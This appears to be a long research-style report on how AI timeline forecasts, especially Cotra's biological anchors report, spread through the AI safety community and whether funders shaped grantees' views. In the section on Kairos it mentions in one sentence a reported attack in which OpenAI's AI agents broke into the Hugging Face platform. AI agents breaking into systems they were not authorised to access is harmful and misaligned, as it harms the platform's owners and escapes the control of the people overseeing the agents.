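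The LessWrong page for Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* lists more than 150 later posts and comments that link to it, from reviews of AI safety charities to advice on careers in AI governance. The latest dates from July 2026. The count overstates the report's reach, because authors often posted the same text on two forums and each copy is listed. In September 2022 the Future Fund, another large funder at the time, linked to the report when it announced a prize for arguments about AI. Several of the posts attack the report, but in 2024 a critique of its evolution anchor, *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, still addressed readers who "defer to the report to determine" their AI timelines.

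### Whom did people defer to?

Clarke voiced his worry about the same ten people two years after Cotra's report came out. He feared overconfidence, and also that groups whose members mostly talked to each other would come to agree for no good reason.

Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on Clarke's post, described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon reach a certain capability. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted believed it. He spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The reports traced back largely to Hassabis, who was in a position to know. He turned out to be right about a year later, but people who heard the reports had much less evidence than it seemed.

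Clarke's survey was open to anyone, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered it in October 2022. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety funders and grantees come from it.) Each respondent could name up to three sources, in order of importance. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, report that Cotra and the respondent's own view were each at least twice as common as any other answer. The next most common were Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (who ran an alignment research nonprofit and had helped Cotra with her report) and Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the AI Futures Project). Clarke and McCaffary also weighted the answers, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall result.

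They also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They labelled one group the Open Philanthropy cluster, though they said they meant nothing substantive by the label. The group combined Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. Someone who named Cotra first and Karnofsky second may have thought they were consulting two independent sources, but Karnofsky's numbers drew on hers.

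Respondents to the survey chose to take part, and people proud of having worked out their own timelines had more reason to do so. The form asked only for names and an order, so the results cannot show how much weight respondents gave each name or why they trusted them. The results also cannot show whether people with Open Philanthropy grants deferred to Cotra more than others did, which would have to be true for the first link of the suspected loop to hold.

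The survey also let respondents decide for themselves what counted as deferring. One forum user suspected afterwards that "inside view", the survey's phrase for one's own view, would have been a flattering label for confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from friends. This user's supposedly independent view owed a lot to hearing that Cotra said 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo said five to seven years. If that was common, the survey understates deference, though Clarke and McCaffary's ranking would still be right about Cotra's influence.

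Under Clarke's proposed norm of naming one's sources, listeners should also ask how a speaker arrived at a timeline. In one of his three sample statements, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors framework, has a median of 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Two of the three examples relied on her, which suggests that her report was influential.

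The norm is easy to follow and would have helped in Gaensbauer's case, but it reveals only whom each person relies on directly. If one person says "I defer to Karnofsky" and another says "I defer to Cotra", both have followed it, but a listener would still need to know that Karnofsky used Cotra's work. Gaensbauer also doubted that people would comply. When he asked people whom they were relying on, they often did not answer.

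### The attack on the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a December 2021 essay that nobody should have relied on the forecast. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* quotes the essay and the replies to it at length. Yudkowsky's first example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the computing power of the brain, projected when machines would match it, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached the projected power in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had ignored the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky objected to comparing brains and computers by their computing power in the first place. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and brains use energy differently.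 In his view they also use computation differently, but we know too little about the difference to see that the comparison is absurd.

He also objected to treating better methods as a steady reduction in the computation required. By his reckoning, Cotra's rate of improvement implied that methods had become about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 2006 techniques and fifty times the computing power could then have reproduced the best AI of 2021, which he considered plainly false. New ideas had made possible things that the old ones could not do at any affordable scale. He expected more such ideas, and thought they would probably bring AI sooner than Cotra's dates.

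Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He thought computing power therefore probably explained more of the progress, partly because researchers find new methods once they have the machines to try them on. Christiano argued from chess that with modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about fifty times less computation than the actual winner, while with modern hardware it could have spent more than a thousand times less. But he conceded that the comparison reverses for a later target, since old chess programs cannot reach the level of 2015 on any amount of hardware. The chess evidence therefore favors hardware for matching past performance and software for reaching a new level, and a forecast of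 transformative AI is about reaching a new level.

Karnofsky responded to the point about the brain's 20 watts. He would have been interested in a forecast based on power use if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose, and had begun to show insect-like abilities at roughly insect levels of power. He thought AI did have such a record with computation, so comparing its computation with that of brains had some value. He also thought it was overconfident to expect a wholly new approach to dominate by 2040, given that deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

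Yudkowsky's remaining criticism is the most relevant to whether agreement among forecasters means anything. He cited a remark by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put powerful AI about thirty years away, and noted that Cotra's 2052 was 32 years from 2020. If forecasters share that habit, their errors are correlated even when none of them has read the others. The researcher Matthew Barnett tested the idea on past predictions that AI Impacts had gathered. An ordinary trend line fitted Platt's rule poorly. After Barnett removed every prediction beyond 2100, a choice he admitted was arbitrary, the median forecast was 25 years away, which fits the rule better, though the pattern isn't strict.

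Alexander was uneasy for a similar reason. Cotra's anchors differed by seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of the six led to dates within twenty years of 2050, close to what other people were already saying. Metaculus had a median of 2052, but its forecasters could have read her report. An expert survey with a median of 2062 came out before the report, so her forecast could not have influenced its respondents. Alexander concluded that the report deserved some weight, but it barely changed his view because it matched what he already believed.

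When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had once worked at a centre with Open Philanthropy funding defended the method as bad but better than every other way to predict timelines. He agreed that some communities had deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy on timelines, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. He added that Yudkowsky's own admirers deferred to him just as much. This is one insider's impression, but if he is right, the forecast would also have spread among people who never applied for a grant.

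### One model, many dates

Cotra's method spread more easily than her forecast date. She published a spreadsheet and a program along with the report, so readers could change the inputs. An early reviewer of her LessWrong post called the report the best thing anyone had written about timelines and advised everyone to derive their own timelines from variations on it. He disagreed with her dates and thought that training would need considerably less computation than she assumed.

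Kokotajlo did something similar. He praised the model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimate of the computation required, according to *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a February 2026 critique. In the simplified calculation above, lowering the training requirement from 10³³ operations to 10²⁹, with the same trends in methods, prices and spending, moves the crossing year from 2041 to about 2030. A forecaster can therefore use Cotra's framework throughout and still disagree with her by a decade or two. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, also reran the model with his own inputs. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period.

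Open Philanthropy staff also changed the model. Davidson, whose earlier report pointed to much longer timelines, published a version in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Two years later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox replaced some of its inputs with measurements from Epoch AI. Methods had improved much faster than Cotra assumed, and the model's forecast moved to 2030.

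| Version | What changed | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Original | About 2050 | Cotra |
| Alexander, 2022 | His own weights on the anchors, less spending, slower fall in prices, faster progress in methods | About 2065 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Cotra, 2022 | Lower bar for "transformative", more confidence in scaling up current methods | 2040 | Epoch AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI speeds up AI research | 2043 | Astral Codex Ten |
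| Crox, 2025 | Davidson's version with Epoch AI's measurements | 2030 | Astral Codex Ten |

These medians span 35 years, so the people who reran the model were not copying a date. But they shared the assumption that the computation people can afford largely determines when transformative AI arrives. If that assumption is wrong, all five forecasts are wrong. The February 2026 critique attacks this shared part of the forecasts. It argues that averaging several guesses helps only if the process that produced them has some connection to reality, and that the evolution anchor, a large calculation dominated by the nervous systems of tiny worms, should have made people doubt the rest of the model.

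A shared model also makes influence harder to trace. If two organisations both use Cotra's framework and somebody shows that methods are improving faster than she assumed, both will shorten their timelines at the same moment without either deferring to the other. The new measurements would be a real common cause, but the size of the change would also depend on the framework they share. Crox's result shows how hard it is to separate the evidence from the framework, since it combines a model from Open Philanthropy's staff with measurements from one of its largest forecasting grantees.

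Readers who adopt a forecaster's model, and not just the resulting date, can tell when to revise the forecast. In the discussion of Clarke's post, Emrik described how a person can replace their own reasoning with somebody else's estimate, possibly becoming more accurate but no longer knowing what would change that estimate. If training costs fall faster than expected, someone who has worked through the spreadsheet can see that the date should be earlier, but a reader who remembers only "2050" has no reason to revise it.

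Cotra's own views have moved further since 2022. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she published forecasts for the end of the year but gave no median date for transformative AI. She gave a 10% chance that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress, and a 5% chance of a system that outperforms the best human expert in every field at similar cost. In March, by then at METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

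The only recent date attributed to Cotra is second-hand. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an automated summary of a post by Redwood Research, gives early 2030 as her estimate for "AI research parity", a narrower milestone than the transformative AI she forecast in 2020. An automated summary is poor evidence for the date. But it has been clear since 2022 that she no longer stands by 2050, so an appeal that still quotes that year as her view is out of date.

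## What do grantees cite when they say that time is short?

By 2026, a funded group arguing for short timelines no longer needed Cotra's 2020 forecast, because it could cite AI models and the companies that make them. A small audit of public documents from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this. None of the writers based a date on one of Coefficient Giving's own forecasts, which would be the clearest case of the first link, but some of their sources are organisations that it funds.

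### The sample and the counting rules

The audit covers three documents by two Coefficient Giving grantees: the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Kairos, which trains newcomers to AI safety and supports university groups. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote two of them. He published *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. It draws on his shorter *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. The third document is a hiring post by Kairos (2026), which had just raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving. The audit compares these with an appeal to donors by METR, which Coefficient Giving does not fund.

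A source counts if the writer uses it to support a date for AGI (or something close to it), or a rate of progress that the writer extends into the future. An organisation counts once per document, however often the writer cites it. In the review, Todd treats the leaders of AI companies as a single group, so they count once there. For each source, the auditor asks who made it, what earlier evidence it rests on, and whether it shares a funder with the group citing it.

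The count leaves out testimony about what AI can already do, such as Todd's quotations from the programmer Andrej Karpathy. It also leaves out sources on chips, electricity and the supply of researchers, which Todd uses to argue that progress will probably slow after about 2030 unless AI takes over the research. OpenAI counts as a company, although Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. Anyone repeating the count should save dated copies, because 80,000 Hours revises its pages.

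| Kind of source | *Will we have AGI by 2030?* | *Shrinking AGI timelines* | Kairos post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's own forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement by a body Coefficient Giving has funded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Survey or group forecast by a body Coefficient Giving has funded | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Measurement or forecast by another group | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| AI company | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
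| Total | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |

All thirteen citations come from Todd, so they are evidence mainly about 80,000 Hours and show very little about other grantees. None is to the funder's own forecasts, but even if the thirteen were a random sample of grantees' citations, the true share citing those forecasts could be as high as 23% at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is larger because the sample is not random. The obvious next sources to count are the pages of *AI 2027* and of training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot.

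Four of the thirteen citations are to organizations that share 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn has given 80,000 Hours a much smaller sum, and his money also reaches METR and the AI Futures Project. Counting him as a shared funder raises the total to seven. The other six citations are to the companies and Samotsvety.

### Companies and trend lines

Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030* opens with statements from the heads of three AI companies. In January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "powerful capabilities" within two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Todd adds Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic and then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in 2025 that AGI might be "several years" away. The article has led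 with these statements since its first version. 80,000 Hours (2025) also told newsletter readers that June that company heads and many AI researchers agreed AGI could arrive by 2030. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer for people considering a career change, begins its case with test results.

Company leaders don't depend on Coefficient Giving's grants, so their statements can't simply be the funder's own view repeated back to it. But they have an interest in short timelines, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and recruit more easily. Todd acknowledges this in the 80,000 Hours review, describing the leaders as selected for optimism and inclined to hype their own work. He still gives them some weight because they see new models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. In the longer article he calls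 them too optimistic, so he opens with people whose dates he doesn't accept.

In Gaensbauer's story from 2018, a widely shared belief about AI turned out to come largely from Hassabis. Todd names his sources, so his readers can tell where the claim came from. But someone who hears only that "80,000 Hours thinks AGI could come by 2030" may not realise that the case again rests partly on Hassabis's opinion.

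Companies also supply data. Todd reports that, in surveys of Anthropic's employees, the estimated boost to their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The AI Futures Project more cautiously estimated that AI had made coders at AI companies about twice as productive, and projected that the boost would reach twenty times in 2028. The projection is a separate analysis, but it shares some evidence with the survey, so the two are not independent signs of fast progress.

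Todd bases his own extrapolation on METR's time horizon. He assumes that, as of September 2026, models can complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. A working month is about 170 hours, nearly six doublings from three hours. At one doubling every four months, the pace Todd uses for the period since 2024, models would reach month-long tasks in about two years, in the second half of 2028. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2030. METR's appeal to donors uses the seven-month figure and the same measurement. The two groups have different main funders, but their agreement isn't independent evidence because both rely on the same curve.

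Todd credits Epoch AI, the only Coefficient Giving grantee among the article's sources, with datasets that "underpin this post", including data on the growth in the computation that companies use for training. He also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which he puts at about $100 billion a year and says has more than tripled annually for over four years. If it tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years, and Todd thinks systems that earned that much would probably be close to AGI. Customers' spending is independent of any grant, but the step from $10 trillion to AGI is Todd's own, and he calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess.

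The funder's own forecast appears only in the article's further reading. Todd recommends Karnofsky's introduction to biological anchors as a guide to an approach that was "popular several years ago", and adds that, on this approach, AI might be reaching the threshold around now. The list also includes Epoch AI's review of forecasting methods, presumably the one in which its staff gave Cotra's model half the weight. A reader could therefore meet her model twice, once by name and once inside an average. Todd also recommends Ege Erdil's case for timelines of several decades, which he calls probably the most influential argument against near-term AGI. Epoch AI published Erdil's piece and also supplied data for Todd's own case.

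### The review of expert forecasts

To check a claim that time is short, a careful reader would use a document like Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (80,000 Hours), which gives the year by which each of five groups sees a 25% chance of AGI.

| Group | 25% chance of AGI by | Organisation behind the forecasts | Has Coefficient Giving funded it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | Their companies | OpenAI, in 2017 |
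| Metaculus users, January 2025 | 2027 | Metaculus | Yes |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Samotsvety | No grant found |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | AI Impacts | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute | Yes |

Three of the five figures come through organisations that Coefficient Giving has funded, and these include the two latest dates. Without them, only 2026 and 2029 would remain, so in this document citing funded organisations weakens the case for short timelines. The dates also don't all refer to the same event. The company leaders' definition is unclear, the researchers were asked about AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than people, and the other three groups used a definition with four conditions, one of them involving robotics.

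Some of the forecasters overlap too. Todd supplements the Samotsvety row with *AI 2027*, which gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland, a leader of Samotsvety, was also involved in *AI 2027*. Todd points this out, but someone reading only a list of names would think the two forecasts were independent.

The review also shows how an outdated forecast can keep being quoted. By February 2026, Metaculus users had moved their 25% date from 2027 to 2029 and their median from 2031 to 2033. Todd updated the text of the review and mentioned that the dates had moved later, but left 2027 in the summary table. A group that copies the table into a funding appeal will therefore quote a date two years earlier than the forecasters' updated one, even if no one meant to exaggerate.

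Todd writes that "none of the forecasts seem especially reliable" and that they neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon. The June 2025 newsletter gave reasons to think there was a good chance that AGI would not arrive by 2030. In the longer article, Todd gives very rough odds of 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else. He adds that these can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. These statements are much more cautious than the fictional charity appeal that illustrated the suspected loop, but someone quoting the numbers could easily leave out the warnings.

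Todd uses the forecasts to justify taking short timelines seriously. He compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode, and argues that nobody should board just because the other 70% disagree. The comparison is persuasive if the 30% have inspected the plane. But if most of them heard about the fault from one mechanic, the 30% measures how far his warning spread. Passengers might still be wise to stay off, since one mechanic with a good reason is enough. So the argument can justify caution even if the experts have copied one another, but it can't establish that the chance of an explosion is 30%.

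### Urgency without a forecast

Kairos wrote that the next couple of years would be critical for building what the field needs, but cited no forecast. Its reasons for growing from three staff in January 2026 to a planned eighteen by the end of the year come from its own programmes. SPAR, its research training programme, received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants attributed their interest to recent events, such as Anthropic's powerful Claude Mythos model or the July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. Funders and grantees could both have reacted to these events, so they are good candidates for a common cause of the belief that time is short.

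Kairos once worried that training beginners would help too late if timelines were short. It used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to people feeling more urgency, with some leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. The new estimate is evidence about how fast worried people change careers, and a funder would be mistaken to treat it as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

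The post also thanks Coefficient Giving for pushing Kairos to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. A citation count misses this kind of influence, so the Kairos post scores zero even though it credits the funder most openly of the three documents. But the credit is for strategy, and nothing in the post suggests that Kairos took its view of timelines from Coefficient Giving.

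### What researchers have found about the field's habits

No published study seems to have counted who cites whose timelines in AI safety. The closest academic work, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024, *First Monday*), argues that people drawn to effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines this process in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Its central claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

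They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of very advanced AI) and follows forum debates. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her career decisions is also influencing industry, the press and policymakers. The notes to a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, more bluntly describe a community propped up by a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

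This comes close to the suspected loop, and the description fits 80,000 Hours well, since it publishes forecasts and career advice on the same pages. But a description of a culture can't show whether the loop or a common cause is responsible. The student might have read the same forums but become worried because the models she was building kept improving. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) also reports that the paper appeared in a special issue introduced with the argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

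Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people from the same camp. They used co-authorship instead of citations because they considered citations a noisy signal of intellectual influence. They also left out preprints, and conference proceedings don't include the forum posts and charity web pages where people argue about timelines. Their result shows that safety researchers mostly work with one another, which makes shared sources more likely, but they didn't measure where those researchers' timelines come from.

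In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked what ten alignment papers cite in support of their central claims. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main result, though with so few papers, the true share that do could be as high as 27.8%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, which he calls a low bar. Todd's review is similarly frank about uncertainty but offers little independent evidence. However, these were technical papers, and Navaie wasn't studying timelines. He coded the papers alone and plans a larger sample of at least thirty with a second coder. A similar protocol would work for documents that cite forecasts.

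People inside the field have raised the same suspicion. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog wrote that views on AGI seemed "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread through social networks and popular writing more than through independent reasoning. One reply objected that this was hard to disprove and asked what exactly the claim was. The objection is fair, because accurate views would be correlated too. aog welcomed Epoch AI as an exception, since its researchers had developed their own outlook, including long timelines. That is hard to explain if grantees simply adopt their funders' views, because Epoch AI gets nearly all its disclosed donations from Coefficient Giving. Some commenters instead suspected bias toward long timelines. One thought that two of Epoch AI's researchers had talked themselves into long timelines so that they could work on exciting technology.

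Interviews also suggest that the field is less uniform than its critics assume. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked seventeen AI safety experts the same questions, starting with whether human-level AI would come and what the first such system would look like, and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. But seventeen people can't represent a whole field, and people who disagree about strategy could still have taken their dates from the same few sources.

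Defenders have said little in direct reply to Ahmed and her colleagues. When a reader posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the few comments were about its formatting and how hard it was to find the main point. Matthews (2026) offers a more general defence in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He argues that sceptics within effective altruism relied too much on institutional consensus and precedent, and that a decade of rapid progress has shown how badly mainstream institutions predict sudden change. A good record is a reason to listen to a group, but it doesn't show that its members reached their views independently.

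## Does funding change what grantees say about timelines?

When one funder pays for so much of a field's work, its money is an obvious possible reason for agreement within the field. Grantees might adjust what they say to please the funder, or the funder might pick people who already agree with it. In the fullest public argument about this, in December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of having held timelines that were too long and of using its grants and reputation to spread them. Today's suspicion is the opposite, that funding encourages timelines that are too short.

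### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky had often criticised Open Philanthropy in private, and he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* so that people who knew better could correct him. He believed that until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the foundation had expected AGI in about 30 years or more and had put the chance of AI ruining humanity at 10% or less, and that these views had controlled its grants. As he recalled it, staff told him in person that its thinking was represented by Cotra's report on timelines and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. By his account, they also said that his own institute should expect grant decisions to rest on roughly those views, and should address those premises if it wanted money.

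Taken literally, this is advice about how to write an application. Someone who expects AGI in ten years can follow it without changing her mind, by arguing that her project would be worth funding even if AGI took thirty. But a programme officer who reads fifty applications that assume her foundation's date may think the applicants agree with it. If a funder with short timelines gave the same advice, it would receive urgent plans instead.

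Yudkowsky thought the influence went beyond applications. When a commenter asked why a mistaken funder would spoil the work of earnest researchers, he blamed both selection and "researchers knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each contributed.

Yudkowsky thought the foundation's staff were under similar pressure. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky also posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Owen Cotton-Barratt described the two reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and let others engage with the reasoning. He granted that it was "kinda" confounding that their writers worked at a big funder, but thought this secondary. Yudkowsky agreed that the writers were earnest, but thought they had failed to see how hard it is to form beliefs about timelines without being influenced by "what plays well with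 our funders and friends". Open Philanthropy also depended on a funder, Good Ventures, for most of its money.

### Staff who would not say

The researcher who defended the biological anchors method in the thread had once worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on Open Philanthropy funding. This researcher agreed that around 2020 the foundation's view was roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin, but said that its staff worked hard to avoid influencing grantees. The researcher once asked a staff member for their view on a question, and the staff member refused to answer because they did not want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". The researcher found this frustrating and protested that people at CHAI had strong opinions of their own and would not adopt someone else's.

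Yudkowsky's recollection and the researcher's can both be accurate. Different staff may have behaved differently, and explaining the foundation's premises to an institute that hopes for a grant differs from discussing an open question with a group that already has a grant. Neither account is supported by a written record, and both speakers had a stake in how people remember those years.

Funders who decline to share their timelines in a meeting do less to avoid influencing grantees if those timelines are already published. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his belief in a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was an important reason for prioritizing the cause, and Cotra's median has been public since 2020. Applicants can also infer a funder's views from the size of its grants to others. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving Yudkowsky's institute between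 $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send.

Withholding the funder's views also addresses conformity but not selection. A grantee who doesn't know the funder's timeline can't adjust her own to match it, so if she agrees, her agreement is stronger evidence. But the programme officer still knows her own timeline when she chooses whom to fund, and can favour applicants who share it.

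### What people near the funder believed

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, recalled that around 2017 a lot of people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people close to the foundation generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Open Philanthropy's money had been lengthening timelines.

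In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely AGI was by each year. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034, then 17 years away. The participants were colleagues who had surely discussed the subject before, so their estimates were not independent, but they drew the curves privately and could not adjust them to match one another's during the exercise. The results are evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford's effective altruists had long timelines, but they are less informative about the influence of Cotra's forecast, which came out three years later.

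Another commenter described a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked everyone to keep this confidential. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. If the recollection is right, public statements from that period made the funder's circle look less concerned about short timelines than it was, and the reason was strategy rather than a wish to please a grantmaker.

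Open Philanthropy was paying for Davidson's case for earlier dates while its best-known forecast still had a median of about 2050, which bears on whether it suppressed shorter timelines among its own analysts. An engineer who had worked on Davidson's 2023 report said that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, answering criticism and checking the results, and had an essentially final version well before ChatGPT appeared. The engineer was answering a possible suspicion that the foundation had held the report back until short timelines became respectable, since it came out about two months after ChatGPT.

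This didn't meet Yudkowsky's standard. He had said in advance that tolerating dissent did not impress him, and that he wanted evidence that dissenters controlled substantial grants or had the foundation's reputation behind them. Some replies argued that grants had followed shorter timelines, but that is a claim about the funder's decisions and doesn't show what applicants felt able to say.

### The superforecasters who did not agree

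In his most specific example, Yudkowsky wrote that a grantmaker could hire self-described superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter looked up the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the likely source, and found that the superforecasters had given 2025 as their 5th percentile, which means a chance of at least 5%. The correction changes the figure but not Yudkowsky's point that they were too cautious.

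A more damaging reply was that the superforecasters did not expect fast progress, as they should have if they had shaded their answers towards Open Philanthropy's or if the foundation had picked forecasters who agreed with it. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reproduces the question, which asked about spending on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of each year. Cotra's projection of $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years, gives about $5.7 billion in 2030, 57 times the superforecasters' figure. The tournament's other experts also forecast far less than Cotra, with a median of $65 million for 2024. By one estimate, OpenAI had already spent about $60 million to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, five months after the tournament ended.

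However, the example is a poor test of what funding does, whichever side uses it. Open Philanthropy stated in 2023 that it had not provided any money specifically for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' future research. The superforecasters were therefore not grantees, though the organisers may have hoped for a grant. Open Philanthropy also went on to support an organisation whose results conflicted sharply with the views of the foundation's own analyst.

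Another set of forecasts comes closer to a test. One commenter cited predictions of AI progress that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned, which had also turned out much too low, as an example probably made without Open Philanthropy's money. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for them. The commenter had searched the foundation's grants and found nothing, probably because it had paid the forecasting company Hypermind directly. Tracing a funder's influence through its published grants, as the funding table earlier in this report does, could miss payments of this kind.

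In this case, funded forecasters underestimated AI progress on a question chosen by somebody close to the funder. The researcher who ran the project guessed that the money had mainly affected which forecasting company he used. As a check, he had also worked with some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and the pace of progress surprised them too. If people with different sponsors and expertise make the same mistake, a shared habit of expecting too little change is a simpler explanation than pressure from a funder.

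Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should move somewhat towards believing that the average superforecaster was worse at AI than Open Philanthropy and had delivered "an honest terrible report". But he still thought it possible that forecasters had sensed in which direction the foundation would welcome disagreement. As evidence that it had such a preference, he cited a contest in which the foundation had paid people to disagree with it.

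### A contest for dissent

Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023, inviting essays that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. An essay could win a prize by changing a judge's estimate, clarifying a concept, or identifying what a disagreement depended on. The judges announced their starting estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

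The contest drew 135 entries, and six won prizes totalling $225,000: two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. Only one of the six was mainly about timelines. It argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. The other five were about AI risk. An Open Philanthropy employee acknowledged in the comments that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. Outside the contest, the foundation gave a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the superforecaster tournament, and called the report the best recent challenge to its worldview. The tournament's superforecasters had also expected slower progress than the foundation did.

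Marius Hobbhahn's argument for shorter timelines, which used Cotra's own model, was among the entries that won nothing.

Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the foundation wanted to look daring without hearing anything that would embarrass it. He wrote that all the money had gone to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, while the foundation's own later updates moved toward shorter timelines and higher risk. He said this was obvious in advance to anyone who understood the foundation's organisational dynamics.

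The employee's explanation doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. The employee wrote that the foundation wanted the best challenges to its views, so nobody should be surprised that the winners were more sceptical of the risk. But the judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 10% to 45%, so someone who argued for 80% would also have challenged all of them. The explanation makes sense only if people expected dissent to come from sceptics. That may have been reasonable in 2023, since Open Philanthropy already worried more about AI than most institutions did, but it is also roughly the blind spot that Yudkowsky described.

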